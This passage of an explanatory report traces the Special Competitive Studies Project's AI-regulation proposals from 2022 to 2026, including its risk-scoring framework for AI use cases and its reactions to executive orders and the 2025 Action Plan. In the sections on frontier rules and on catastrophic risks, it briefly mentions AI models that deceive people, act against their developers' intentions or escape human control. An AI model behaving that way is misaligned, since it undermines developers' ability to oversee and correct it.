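# The Special Competitive Studies Project on AI regulation, safety and frontier risk

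## What is SCSP, and how did it first say AI should be regulated?

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a Washington nonprofit that advises the US government on artificial intelligence and other new technologies. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon and White House official, founded it in October 2021. SCSP's team page lists Schmidt as chair and Bajraktari as president and chief executive. Its purpose is to make the United States more competitive, above all against China. The founders called rivalry with China "the defining feature of world politics today" in SCSP's first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022). In October 2026, SCSP still described its aim as helping America win a technological and economic contest that runs to 2030.

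SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Schmidt chaired the commission and Bajraktari was its executive director. Its mandate ended in the month SCSP began. In SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt named a bipartisan board of former defence and security figures and said he had modelled the project on a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Many of the commission's staff moved to SCSP, including its former general counsel and former director of operations, who are both listed on SCSP's *Who We Are* page. *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, is more critical of the move, saying that Schmidt took most of a government body's staff and put them to work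 on a private venture.

SCSP is privately funded, and the available documents suggest that the money comes from Schmidt. At its launch SCSP described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the "Schmidt Innovation Fund". This is apparently the fund on ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* page, because the tax data there list Bajraktari and other senior SCSP staff among its officers and key employees. The fund spent $313 million in 2024 across many programmes, but the data include no separate figure for SCSP, so its budget is unclear. Schmidt also has business interests in the field. In a May 2023 disclosure to a House committee, Schmidt (2023) listed "numerous investments" and roles at companies including SandboxAQ and Rebellion Defense, alongside his SCSP directorship. This does not show that his interests shaped any particular recommendation,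 but it is a reason to ask which companies would bear the cost of each proposal.

SCSP issued its 2022 and 2023 proposals on regulation as an organisation, and Bajraktari, as its president, gave the Senate a short version. These proposals are separate from what Schmidt says about AI in his own name and from the articles SCSP staff sign as personal views.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A sector regulator is an agency that oversees one field, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft. Light-touch regulation relies on existing law and voluntary standards, and imposes few new binding duties on developers. The National Taxpayers Union's *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance* applies the phrase to Japan's principles-based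 policy and likens it to Britain's, under which existing regulators apply AI principles that are not set out in statute.

### The four principles of 2022

SCSP first set out its position in *An American Approach to AI Governance*, the third chapter of its September 2022 report. Its case for regulating AI rested largely on competition. SCSP argued that a country that lets AI cause visible harm invites a public backlash and then heavy-handed rules, while one that thinks only about minimising risk imposes such rules from the start and loses investment and adoption. It thought the European Union was closer to the second mistake, because small firms might not be able to afford to comply with its planned AI Act. It was less critical of Britain's approach, though it noted that Britain had not yet put it into law. A year later, SCSP also argued that the government owes its citizens AI that respects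 their constitutional rights, whatever China or any other country does.

Four principles follow from this. The first is to govern AI by sector, according to its uses and outcomes. An image classifier's error matters far more in a cancer clinic than in a photo album, so a single rule for both will be too strict for one or too loose for the other. SCSP thought that a central regulator with authority over many kinds of use would create "problems and inefficiencies", and cited the legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq, who doubt that such a body would work politically or even constitutionally. SCSP did want agencies to share what they learn, since lessons about the safety of self-driving cars probably apply in part to medical devices.

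Second, SCSP wanted the government to empower and modernize its existing regulators, which know their industries and have adapted to new technology before. The FDA traces its consumer-protection role to a 1906 law, and the FAA dates from 1958. Both later extended their oversight to software, which neither was created to regulate. Existing regulators lack AI talent, infrastructure and training, and SCSP expected them to get these only if political leaders made AI a priority. The chapter gives no cost estimate, and its first step was to find out what each agency lacked.

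SCSP acknowledged a weakness in this principle in an endnote to *Governance of Generative AI*, a September 2023 memo. American courts were becoming less willing to defer to agencies' interpretations of the law, and more inclined to require clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a major question. If that goes far enough, agencies can't apply old statutes to AI, and a plan that relies on existing powers will need new legislation anyway. SCSP urged Congress to prepare for this possibility by building the capacity to write more precise law.

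The third principle is to concentrate on high-consequence uses, SCSP's term for uses of AI that affect society enough to need a regulator's attention. SCSP recommends this focus because nobody can govern every use. In 2022 it described these uses by the harm they might do, such as widespread discrimination and violations of due process, and accepted that restricting them would take new laws or executive action. By mid-2023 it had widened the term to include uses with large benefits, so that regulators would also encourage the most valuable ones.

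Fourth, SCSP wanted to strengthen forms of governance other than regulation, such as voluntary standards, independent audits, journalism, advocacy, and conditions in government contracts. These adjust faster than rules, which matters when the technology changes every few months. But SCSP proposed them for "non-critical" harms, and conceded in an endnote that they had not been enough in high-risk areas such as avionics and medical devices, which companies have never been left to govern alone.

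The first, second and fourth principles are light-touch in the ordinary sense. The third is not quite, because it ends in enforceable restrictions. None of the four settles how to regulate general-purpose models. A chatbot that tutors children, drafts contracts and helps with chemistry homework falls under several agencies or none, and no principle attaches a duty to the model itself. That gap was easy to overlook in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

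### A menu for a new authority

In June 2023 SCSP returned to the idea of a central body, which it had shown little enthusiasm for nine months earlier. Its eight-page *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) lists ways to build one. SCSP called it a menu and recommended none of the options.

The new body would set common requirements for identifying high-consequence uses, so that agencies don't apply different tests, and would handle reviews of individual AI tools. It could do each job directly or by supporting other agencies. In most versions, a developer would submit a tool to the central body, which would pass it to the right sector agency for a full review.

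The menu has three places to put such a body:

- A new standalone agency. It would gather expertise in one place and could see across the boundaries between agencies. It would also cost the most to set up and take the longest, and it might draw the work away from the sector regulators who know their fields.
- A new office inside an existing department or agency, such as the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission. This is quicker and cheaper, and the office could borrow its host's legal powers. But the host might bend the office to its own priorities, and other agencies might stop seeing it as neutral.
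- A unit in the Executive Office of the President, for instance within the Office of Management and Budget. It would sit on neutral ground among the agencies. It could not issue regulations itself, and it could not make independent agencies follow its guidance.

US law separates executive agencies from independent ones, and neither kind can compel the other. Even a standalone AI agency would therefore, like the White House option, depend on voluntary coordination to get a common standard across government. SCSP also worried about rubber-stamping in nearly every arrangement, because a sector agency may approve a tool without proper scrutiny if a central office has already reviewed it.

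Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, enters mostly through the question of who does the reviewing. SCSP described four ways to staff the body:

- Permanent government employees would have fewer conflicts of interest than outsiders, though some might go easy on companies they hope to join later. They are expensive, because AI specialists command market salaries, and they may lose touch with developments in industry. Fees from developers could cover part of the bill, but an authority that depends on fees has a reason to please the companies that pay them.
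- A small core staff with rotating fellows from companies and universities would cost less and know the latest technology. The trouble is that a fellow could study one company's confidential submission and then go to work for a competitor. Non-disclosure agreements would help, at the price of putting some good candidates off. Developers might decline to submit tools at all.
- A small core staff with outside experts on contract would cost less again, since the experts keep their jobs and stay where they live. SCSP doubted that part-timers could find enough hours for complicated reviews, and thought too many might have to step aside over conflicts.
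- A small core staff with a federally funded research and development centre, a research organisation that the government sponsors, would spread the cost over several agencies and keep expertise in one place for longer. It would not necessarily save money. If the centre also took private clients, the conflicts would return.

SCSP didn't choose between the options, but its reasoning leans toward leaving rule-making to the sector agencies. It counted the White House unit's inability to regulate as an advantage because that would push rule-making back to those agencies, and it counted it as a drawback that a standalone agency would tend to draw that work away from them. SCSP seems somewhat more open to a standalone agency in *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a one-page draft chart of the same choices. The chart credits a standalone agency with more flexibility and agility in responding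 to fast technical change, a point missing from the full memo.

### The September 2023 memo

Three months later, in September, SCSP did make recommendations, in a memo on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code) that went to the president and Congress as part of a larger report. SCSP's staff had mixed views on how fast to regulate. SCSP wrote in the memo that regulation "rightly moves slowly in the United States", while Rama Elluru, the senior director in charge of the work, warned in SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Generative AI Governance and Foreign Policy Memos* (2023) that policy and law must not fall behind AI.

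In September, SCSP restated the four principles with one amendment, that Congress should over time consider a central AI authority alongside existing regulators, to handle issues that cut across sectors and fill gaps between them. SCSP ranked this fourth of five actions by urgency and called it a longer-term goal that might or might not be realized. It described an authority that "can regulate", but it had said in June that a unit in the Executive Office of the President could not do so. If Congress took the September wording literally, it would be choosing between a new agency and a new office in an existing one.

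Two other proposals would impose duties sooner. SCSP wanted Congress to turn agreed ethical principles, such as transparency, into legal requirements. For example, the law could require companies to provide information about their commercial generative AI models and the data used to train them. SCSP pointed to "model cards", short documents in which developers record a model's intended use, performance and limits. It didn't say who would receive the information or what the penalty for withholding it would be, so the burden on developers is hard to judge. SCSP was more specific about platforms that distribute content, which would have to support a technical standard for provenance, meaning a record of whether AI generated or altered a piece of content. A federal body would monitor and enforce this while protecting the platforms' intellectual property.

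SCSP wanted the United States and Britain to use the coming AI safety summit in Britain to found a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR) under the G20. China would be a member, which makes this the most surprising proposal from a group organised around competition with China. The forum would work on three problems: criminal and terrorist use of generative AI, its most damaging effects on society, and its use by one state against another's sovereignty, as in influence operations. SCSP thought a formal treaty unlikely, so it proposed "soft law" instead. The forum would agree on standards, national regulators would adopt them independently, and members would review one another's regulators to put political pressure on laggards. The precedent was the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in a similar way.

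Membership would extend beyond the G20 through a compute threshold, a minimum number of operations used to train a model. Any country would get a vote if a company headquartered there had a model that passed the threshold. SCSP gave no number, but suggested that the Falcon 40B model might qualify the United Arab Emirates. The threshold would only determine membership, and wouldn't impose a safety duty on developers of large models. The companies would also get a voting representative. SCSP had worried at length in June about reviewers with ties to industry, but it didn't explain in September why firms voting on the standards for their own products would be less of a problem.

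The proposals of 2022 and 2023 vary a good deal in how heavy they are:

| Proposal | What it would do | Light-touch? |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulation (2022, 2023) | Agencies apply powers they already hold to AI | Yes |
| Election code of conduct (2023) | Companies agree voluntary rules on synthetic media, with a federal standards agency as convener | Yes |
| G20 forum (2023) | Countries adopt shared standards under peer pressure | Yes |
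| Recourse for people whom high-risk AI harms (2022) | Agencies adapt existing rules, in many cases, so that people can challenge a decision | Partly |
| Facial recognition (2022) | Sector regulators enforce limits on particular uses, without banning the technology | Partly |
| Privacy (2022) | Congress passes a broad federal law on personal data | No |
| Training-data and model disclosure (2023) | Developers of commercial generative AI owe a new legal duty | No |
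| Provenance standard (2023) | Platforms must support it, and a federal body enforces it | No |
| Central AI authority (2023) | A new regulator covers gaps and cross-sector issues, if Congress creates it | No |

The binding items mostly concern what information companies collect and disclose, and how they label content. None would require the developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous abilities or to get permission before releasing it.

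### What SCSP told the Senate

On 24 October 2023 Bajraktari joined the second of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from invited experts. The *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* lists five elements of a national AI strategy: funding, tools, people, organisation and governance. Funding meant $32 billion for non-defence AI research and development, a figure he took from NSCAI. The tools were shared computing power and data for researchers. On people, he asked for more visas for skilled workers and a commission on automation. On organisation, he asked for a White House technology council chaired by the vice president.

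In two paragraphs on governance, Bajraktari said existing regulators should manage AI by sector for now and focus on highly consequential uses. He added that "in the longer term" a central authority could cover what they miss. He also promised a framework for identifying highly consequential uses, and SCSP later published it.

How much to read into the order is debatable. The forum was about innovation, according to Senator Martin Heinrich's office in *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation* (2023), so a witness would naturally open with research money. Senators also took up the money most readily. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, closed the forum by calling $32 billion a floor, the law firm DLA Piper reported in *AI experts, Schumer call for "robust, sustained federal investment" in artificial intelligence* (2023). The omissions are harder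 to explain by the forum's subject. Bajraktari had room for visa caps and classroom guidelines, but he left out the disclosure duty, the provenance requirement and the G20 forum, all of which SCSP had proposed the month before.

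## How does SCSP decide which uses of AI need a regulator?

The framework that Bajraktari promised the Senate came out about two weeks later, in November 2023. SCSP wrote it with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that works largely for the US military and space agencies. The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* gives sector regulators a method for picking out the AI uses in their field that deserve attention. In September, SCSP had asked the White House's science and budget offices for such a tool, with room for each agency's expertise but standard enough for companies to predict which uses would count.

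The European Union's draft AI Act already sorted uses by risk. SCSP and the laboratory thought its categories were too rigid and ignored the benefits of AI, according to Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI*. SCSP's Rama Elluru told Axios that missing out on those benefits is "a big harm in itself". SCSP and the laboratory instead proposed a procedure that regulators can repeat as the technology changes.

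### The four steps

A regulator can start at three points in a system's life: when it foresees a new application, when a developer is building one or proposing it to the regulator, or after an existing system has had a large effect on society. It then takes four steps:

1. **First filter.** The regulator asks whether the use has foreseeable harms that could significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or benefits large enough to justify strong encouragement. If it has neither, the assessment ends there.
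2. **Parallel assessment.** The regulator lists the harms and the benefits separately and estimates the size of each. It counts the effects of building the system, for instance on data workers or the environment, as well as the effects of using it.
3. **Final decision.** The regulator uses those estimates to decide whether the use is highly consequential.
4. **Periodic reassessment.** The regulator checks from time to time whether the system or its setting has changed. It can do this for one product, such as a medical device, or for a whole class, such as AI that decides on credit. SCSP left open whether companies should report changes, as they report defective products, or regulators should look for them.

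SCSP wants regulators to consult outside experts and the public, and to write down their reasons at every step. It also recommends a registry of past assessments that the public could comment on, with exceptions for national security and justified trade secrets.

### How the scoring works

The second step uses ten categories of harm, each with a matching category of benefit. SCSP adapted the harm categories from a Microsoft list and gives examples of each in an appendix.

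| Harm | Matching benefit | One example of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Physical health | Medical misdiagnosis |
| Emotional or psychological injury | Emotional or psychological health | Addiction |
| Opportunity loss | Opportunity access | Discrimination in hiring |
| Economic loss | Economic access | Discrimination in credit |
| Liberty loss | Liberty protection | False accusation |
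| Privacy loss | Privacy protection | Loss of anonymity |
| Negative environmental impact | Positive environmental impact | Unnecessary carbon emissions |
| Manipulation | Incentivization | Disinformation |
| Social detriment | Social improvement | Election interference |
| Operational degradation | Operational improvement | Loss of workers' skills |

The regulator scores each harm on eight factors. Four measure severity:

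- Scale is how acute the harm is.
- Scope is how widely it spreads.
- Disproportionality is whether it falls harder on some groups than on others.
- Duration is how long it lasts, including how hard it is to appeal or recover.

The other four measure likelihood:

- Probability is the chance that the harm occurs, taking into account whether it has happened before.
- Frequency is how often people would experience it.
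- Lack of detectability is the chance that nobody finds the fault in time to prevent or limit the harm.
- Lack of optionality is how little choice people have about being subject to the system.

Benefits have six factors. Scale, scope, duration and proportionality (how evenly the benefit reaches different groups) measure impact, while probability and frequency measure likelihood.

For each factor, the regulator can use ranked labels, from "very low" to "very high", or numbers from 1 to 5. SCSP says the numbers only show order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. A second appendix nevertheless shows how to calculate with them. The regulator adds up the four severity scores and divides by the maximum of 20, does the same for likelihood, and multiplies the two results to get a magnitude between 0.04 and 1. A category's score is the weighted or unweighted average of the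 magnitudes within it.

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The regulator considers two physical harms. The system might rank a heart attack as a minor complaint, and patients it ranks low might catch an infection during a longer wait. The benefit is that the system might spot critical illness sooner. The scores below are an illustration and do not come from SCSP.

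| Factor | Misdiagnosis | Infection | Earlier diagnosis (benefit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Scope | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Disproportionality, or proportionality for the benefit | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Duration | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Severity or impact** | 15/20 = 0.75 | 7/20 = 0.35 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Probability | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Frequency | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lack of detectability | 4 | 2 | – |
| Lack of optionality | 5 | 4 | – |
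| **Likelihood** | 14/20 = 0.70 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| **Magnitude** | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.60 |

Whether this system is highly consequential depends on which rule the regulator picks. SCSP lists seven questions that a regulator might ask. Some compare harms with a threshold, others compare harms with benefits, and one is whether many small effects add up to something important. SCSP gives no values for the thresholds.

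If the regulator sets its threshold at 0.5, misdiagnosis exceeds it on its own. But SCSP suggests judging whole categories, partly because they are easier to compare across sectors, and the average for physical injury is only 0.35. The lower score for infection pulls the average down, which is odd because a second risk doesn't make the system safer. Giving misdiagnosis nine times the weight of infection raises the average to 0.49, still just below the threshold. The regulator could instead decide that the benefit, at 0.60, makes the system highly consequential by itself. Or it could note that the benefit outweighs the harms, in which case SCSP says the regulator might let the system go ahead or even encourage it.

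A deeper problem is that adding and multiplying scores only makes sense if the gaps between them reflect real differences in severity. A harm with severity scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 totals 8, and one with 3, 2, 2 and 2 totals 9. If "very high" counted as 7 instead of 5, the first harm would total 10 and overtake the second. A scale that only ranks severity gives no reason to choose 5 over 7, so close results shouldn't carry much weight.

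Scoring also requires judgement. For physical injury, SCSP tells regulators to give a 5 where there are clear risks, for example because safeguards are minimal, and a 1 where safeguards are adequate. A hospital that had a nurse check every ranking could therefore expect a lower score. This is a useful incentive to add safeguards, but the regulator has to know how well the check works, and SCSP concedes that assessments before release may rest on limited information and hypothetical assumptions.

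This flexibility makes it harder for companies to predict how agencies will classify their systems. Two agencies could give the same system identical scores and still classify it differently. SCSP expects consistency to come from repeated use of one template and a public library of assessments, so consistency depends heavily on agencies publishing their assessments.

### What happens after the decision

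The framework identifies which uses of AI deserve attention and leaves the choice of rule to the regulator. When SCSP released it, Elluru said a regulator might encourage a use, reduce its harms or ban it. A company whose product is judged highly consequential therefore can't tell whether to expect a subsidy or a ban. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a system's risk category largely determines what its provider must do. SCSP said in a one-page summary that its approach "aligns with" the EU's. Both rank AI by risk, but they differ in what follows from the ranking.

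### Uses, models or developers?

The main objection to the framework is that it could miss dangerous abilities in general-purpose models. SCSP designed it to assess whole AI systems and their concrete effects, not their components. This suits the hospital system, which has one purpose and an obvious regulator, but a general-purpose model may be a component of thousands of systems. Suppose such a model can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. A health regulator might examine its use in hospitals and a financial regulator its use in banks, but neither would have much reason to test for that ability.

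*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which came out four months before the framework, offered an alternative. It proposed safety standards for developing and deploying frontier models, and disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection so that regulators could see how the models were being developed.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reject both uses and models as the main trigger for frontier rules. They give three arguments against regulating by use. First, some of the most worrying risks, such as a model that deceives people, arise during training, and users can't detect or fix them. Second, lawmakers can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose model. Third, rules on use can burden far more people than rules on developers. They cite a 2025 Texas bill on AI in "consequential" decisions,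 under which a business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

The first two arguments have some force against SCSP's framework, because its filter depends on foreseeable effects. A regulator can also act after a system has had a large effect, but that is too late if the harm is catastrophic. The third argument applies less well, because the filter should remove trivial uses early and a classification imposes no paperwork until a regulator writes a rule.

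Rules triggered by models have other problems. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding by reasoning before it answered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid that mistake, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Rules triggered by models also wouldn't cover a company that fails to stop a spy from stealing its training methods.

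Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare this to banking, where a product's safety depends on how the firm behaves day to day, and contrast it with medicines, which rarely become riskier after leaving the factory. Developers' duties could range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants, but Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between them.

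They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but they think courts and regulators know how to deal with that, especially with so few firms to watch. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller developers. They admit they "do not have any very good answer" for that case.

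Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree with SCSP less than they seem to. Their scheme leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces, and they accept that some rules on use may be justified. The hospital system would fall outside their scheme but clearly within SCSP's. A country could use SCSP's method where the danger comes from the setting, and regulate large developers where it comes from what a model can do or how a company handles the model. The main disagreement is over whether sector agencies can cover the second kind of danger, and they probably can't without help.

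SCSP could answer this objection by pointing to the central authority it suggested in September 2023 for issues that cross sectors or fall between them. That answer would work if Congress let the authority regulate models or developers directly. If the authority could only pass tools on to sector agencies, it wouldn't help when no sector fits. When SCSP restated its four principles in November, it didn't mention a central authority.

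### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The appendix of harms has no entry for AI that helps people build weapons, carries out cyberattacks or escapes human control. The nearest entries are damage to critical infrastructure, "technology-facilitated violence" and exposure to toxic chemicals. The "loss of autonomy" entry is about people who lose control of their own thoughts or actions.

SCSP knew about these dangers. Its September memo named cybersecurity, biological risks and "algorithmic misalignment", meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. SCSP may have left them out of its examples because it started with the Microsoft list. It calls the examples illustrative, so a regulator can add more.

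Adding them wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the scoring works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose, again with invented scores, that the pathogen case gets a 5 each for scale, scope and duration, but a 2 for disproportionality, because a pandemic would threaten nearly everyone. It gets a 1 each for probability and frequency, a 4 for lack of detectability and a 5 for lack of optionality. The magnitude is 0.85 × 0.55, or about 0.47, which is lower than the hospital's misdiagnosis risk. SCSP's rules allow a regulator to overrule that result, and a sensible one would, but the regulator would have to notice the danger some other way than from the score.

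### Has any agency adopted it?

There is no public sign that any agency has used SCSP's framework, and SCSP's own page for it names none. Stephanie Tolbert, who led the study at Johns Hopkins, hoped it would lead to a public registry of assessments, but none seems to have followed.

The closest official parallel to SCSP's method is a White House budget office memo of April 2025. It requires federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, according to *Memo 25-21* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The memo mainly covers the government's own use of AI, so it isn't evidence that others have adopted SCSP's method. A 2026 executive order singles out frontier models by their cyber capabilities, regardless of sector or use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

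## How has SCSP responded to executive orders and the 2025 AI Action Plan?

SCSP welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in detail in July 2025. It doesn't appear to have issued a statement on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, or on the June 2026 order that invites companies to show the government new models before release. SCSP released its framework about a week after Biden signed his order. The framework starts from what people use AI for, while Biden's order put a duty on the developers of the largest models, whatever their use.

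### Biden's order and its revocation

Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government before training a "dual-use foundation model" (a general-purpose model with possible military or criminal uses) with significantly more computing power than GPT-4, and then to report on their work, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The order also required NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) and to provide environments for testing AI systems.

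SCSP could have liked some parts of Biden's order and disliked others. The order's reporting duty was a narrower version of the disclosure duty SCSP had proposed a month earlier. But the order used computing power to decide which companies had to report to the government, while SCSP had used it only to decide membership of its G20 forum.

The White House (2023) published more than two dozen favourable reactions to the order, including those of Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, the AFL-CIO and the Federation of American Scientists. SCSP isn't on the list, but this is weak evidence of its view because the White House chose whom to quote.

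President Trump revoked Biden's order early in his second term. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, which also revoked other AI policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and called for an action plan, according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The new order set no testing requirement.

SCSP took part in the public consultation that followed, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025 to ask what the plan should contain. The consultation was already tilted towards fewer rules, because one stated purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The office received 10,068 relevant responses, according to the consultation's official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*.

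In *Winning the AI Race*, an SCSP newsletter on the finished plan, Bajraktari confirmed that SCSP had sent a response, but he described only parts of it. One part stressed the urgency of building large, secure computing facilities with plenty of energy. He also appears to quote the response when he says the plan's ultimate goal should be American leadership that ends in "prosperous and secure artificial general intelligence (AGI)". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The newsletter doesn't explain what would make AGI secure or mention whether SCSP's response recommended any tests for it.

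### What SCSP praised in the Action Plan

The administration published the AI Action Plan, its national AI strategy, on 23 July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, credits the Action Plan to the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and international leadership.

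Most of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* is about growth, but it also contains safety measures. It gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It also calls for research on how models work and how to control them. To make it harder to build biological weapons, it would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

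Trump signed three companion orders. They sped up permits for data centres, promoted exports of American AI, and required ideological neutrality in the models that federal agencies buy. None dealt with testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

On the day the AI Action Plan was released, SCSP (2025) issued a short press release calling it "a critical step" and saying its three pillars broadly matched SCSP's own long-held vision. SCSP listed investment in chips and data centres, stronger defences, talent, data, and the adoption of American AI by allies. The list doesn't include deregulation, and SCSP tied "unleashing private sector innovation" to investment in infrastructure. The release also doesn't mention CAISI, evaluations or biosecurity.

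Bajraktari went further in the newsletter, writing on SCSP's behalf. He praised the plan under the heading "Advancing AI Dominance Through Deregulation" and described how the White House would look for federal rules that hinder AI and simplify or remove them. He did not name any rule that SCSP wanted removed. He wrote that SCSP supports an "innovation-driven approach" that advances American values, protects national security and promotes "targeted oversight of high-consequence AI applications".

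Bajraktari said the AI Action Plan's proposal to rein in Federal Trade Commission investigations that place undue liability on AI developers was in line with SCSP's advice to focus on high-consequence applications. SCSP had used that principle in 2022 to argue for enforceable limits on the most harmful uses, but Bajraktari used it to defend less enforcement. The proposal and the principle fit together loosely at best. The plan's criterion is whether an investigation burdens innovation, while SCSP's framework is based on how much harm or benefit a use might bring. An investigation into a very harmful use could burden innovation a good deal and still deserve to go ahead.

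Bajraktari supported strict rules on exports. The plan would tighten controls on advanced chips, for example by using location checks to track where buyers install them, and he said SCSP had supported enforcement of such controls since its founding. These controls restrict companies and can reduce their sales. SCSP's support for deregulation therefore does not extend to rules that keep technology from China.

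### What SCSP left out

In the newsletter, Bajraktari noted some of the plan's safety measures, including investment in assurance (ways of showing that a system is reliable), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness and control. He also mentioned new testing frameworks, red-teaming and preparation for AI incidents, and said the government would check foreign AI for hidden backdoors.

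But he reported these without comment. Elsewhere in the newsletter he repeatedly pointed out where the plan matched SCSP's recommendations on permits, fusion energy, military adoption, worker training, exports and chip controls. He made no such claim for interpretability or control research. SCSP may well support that research, but the newsletter gives no sign that SCSP had asked for it.

He left out CAISI and biosecurity. The omission of CAISI matters more for SCSP's views on regulation, because its sector approach had left open who tests American frontier models and for what. In the most specific evaluation the newsletter describes, NIST would examine foreign models, particularly Chinese ones, for political censorship.

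Bajraktari also did not ask for anything the plan lacked. He concluded that carrying it out would take coordination with industry, long-term investment and a focus on national security "without throttling innovation". SCSP was still promoting this assessment in November 2025, when *White House Takes Action on AI* (2025), a syndicated News USA feature, repeated his praise of the plan.

### State laws

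The Action Plan says the federal government should not send AI funding to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but should also not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. Bajraktari described only the funding restriction. He wrote that agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, so that federal funds support innovation and don't reinforce "restrictive regimes". His wording is approving, but it concerns conditions on grants and does not endorse overriding state laws.

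Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, was already being debated. Earlier that summer, senators had voted to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from the federal budget bill, according to Debevoise's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What's Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025). Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025, using federal funding and enforcement to pressure states, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that would create a national framework, according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation's blog.

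SCSP has no clear public position on the moratorium, the December order or the draft act, and its earlier principles don't imply one. An organisation that wants expert federal agencies to regulate each sector might see 50 sets of state rules as a nuisance, or it might equally want states to cover whatever those agencies miss. SCSP acknowledged in 2023 that some issues fall between sectors. If Congress blocked state laws without creating new federal duties, nobody would be responsible for those issues.

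### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the conservative outlet The Blaze, it gave the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for deciding when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then offer the model to the government, which has up to 30 days to assess it before anyone else gets access. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

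Observers disagreed about how much the order changed. In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter called it a notable departure for an administration that had otherwise put innovation first. CSIS, a Washington think tank, was more sceptical in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. CSIS seems closer to the truth about the companies' obligations, since the order added none, though it did bring more agencies into the testing.

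SCSP doesn't appear to have taken an institutional position on the June order. Martijn Rasser, an SCSP staff member, criticised it in a personal capacity. SCSP had reason to comment, because its earlier work recommended voluntary measures only for "non-critical" harms. The order relies on such measures for a critical risk, models that might find serious security flaws by themselves.

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, but Conner (2026) described the framework as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

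Bajraktari spoke at Harvard six days after the September announcement, alongside Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Both described a tight race with China. Sullivan also warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

### Has SCSP dropped its 2023 proposals?

Few of SCSP's 2023 ideas on regulation survive in its two responses to the Action Plan:

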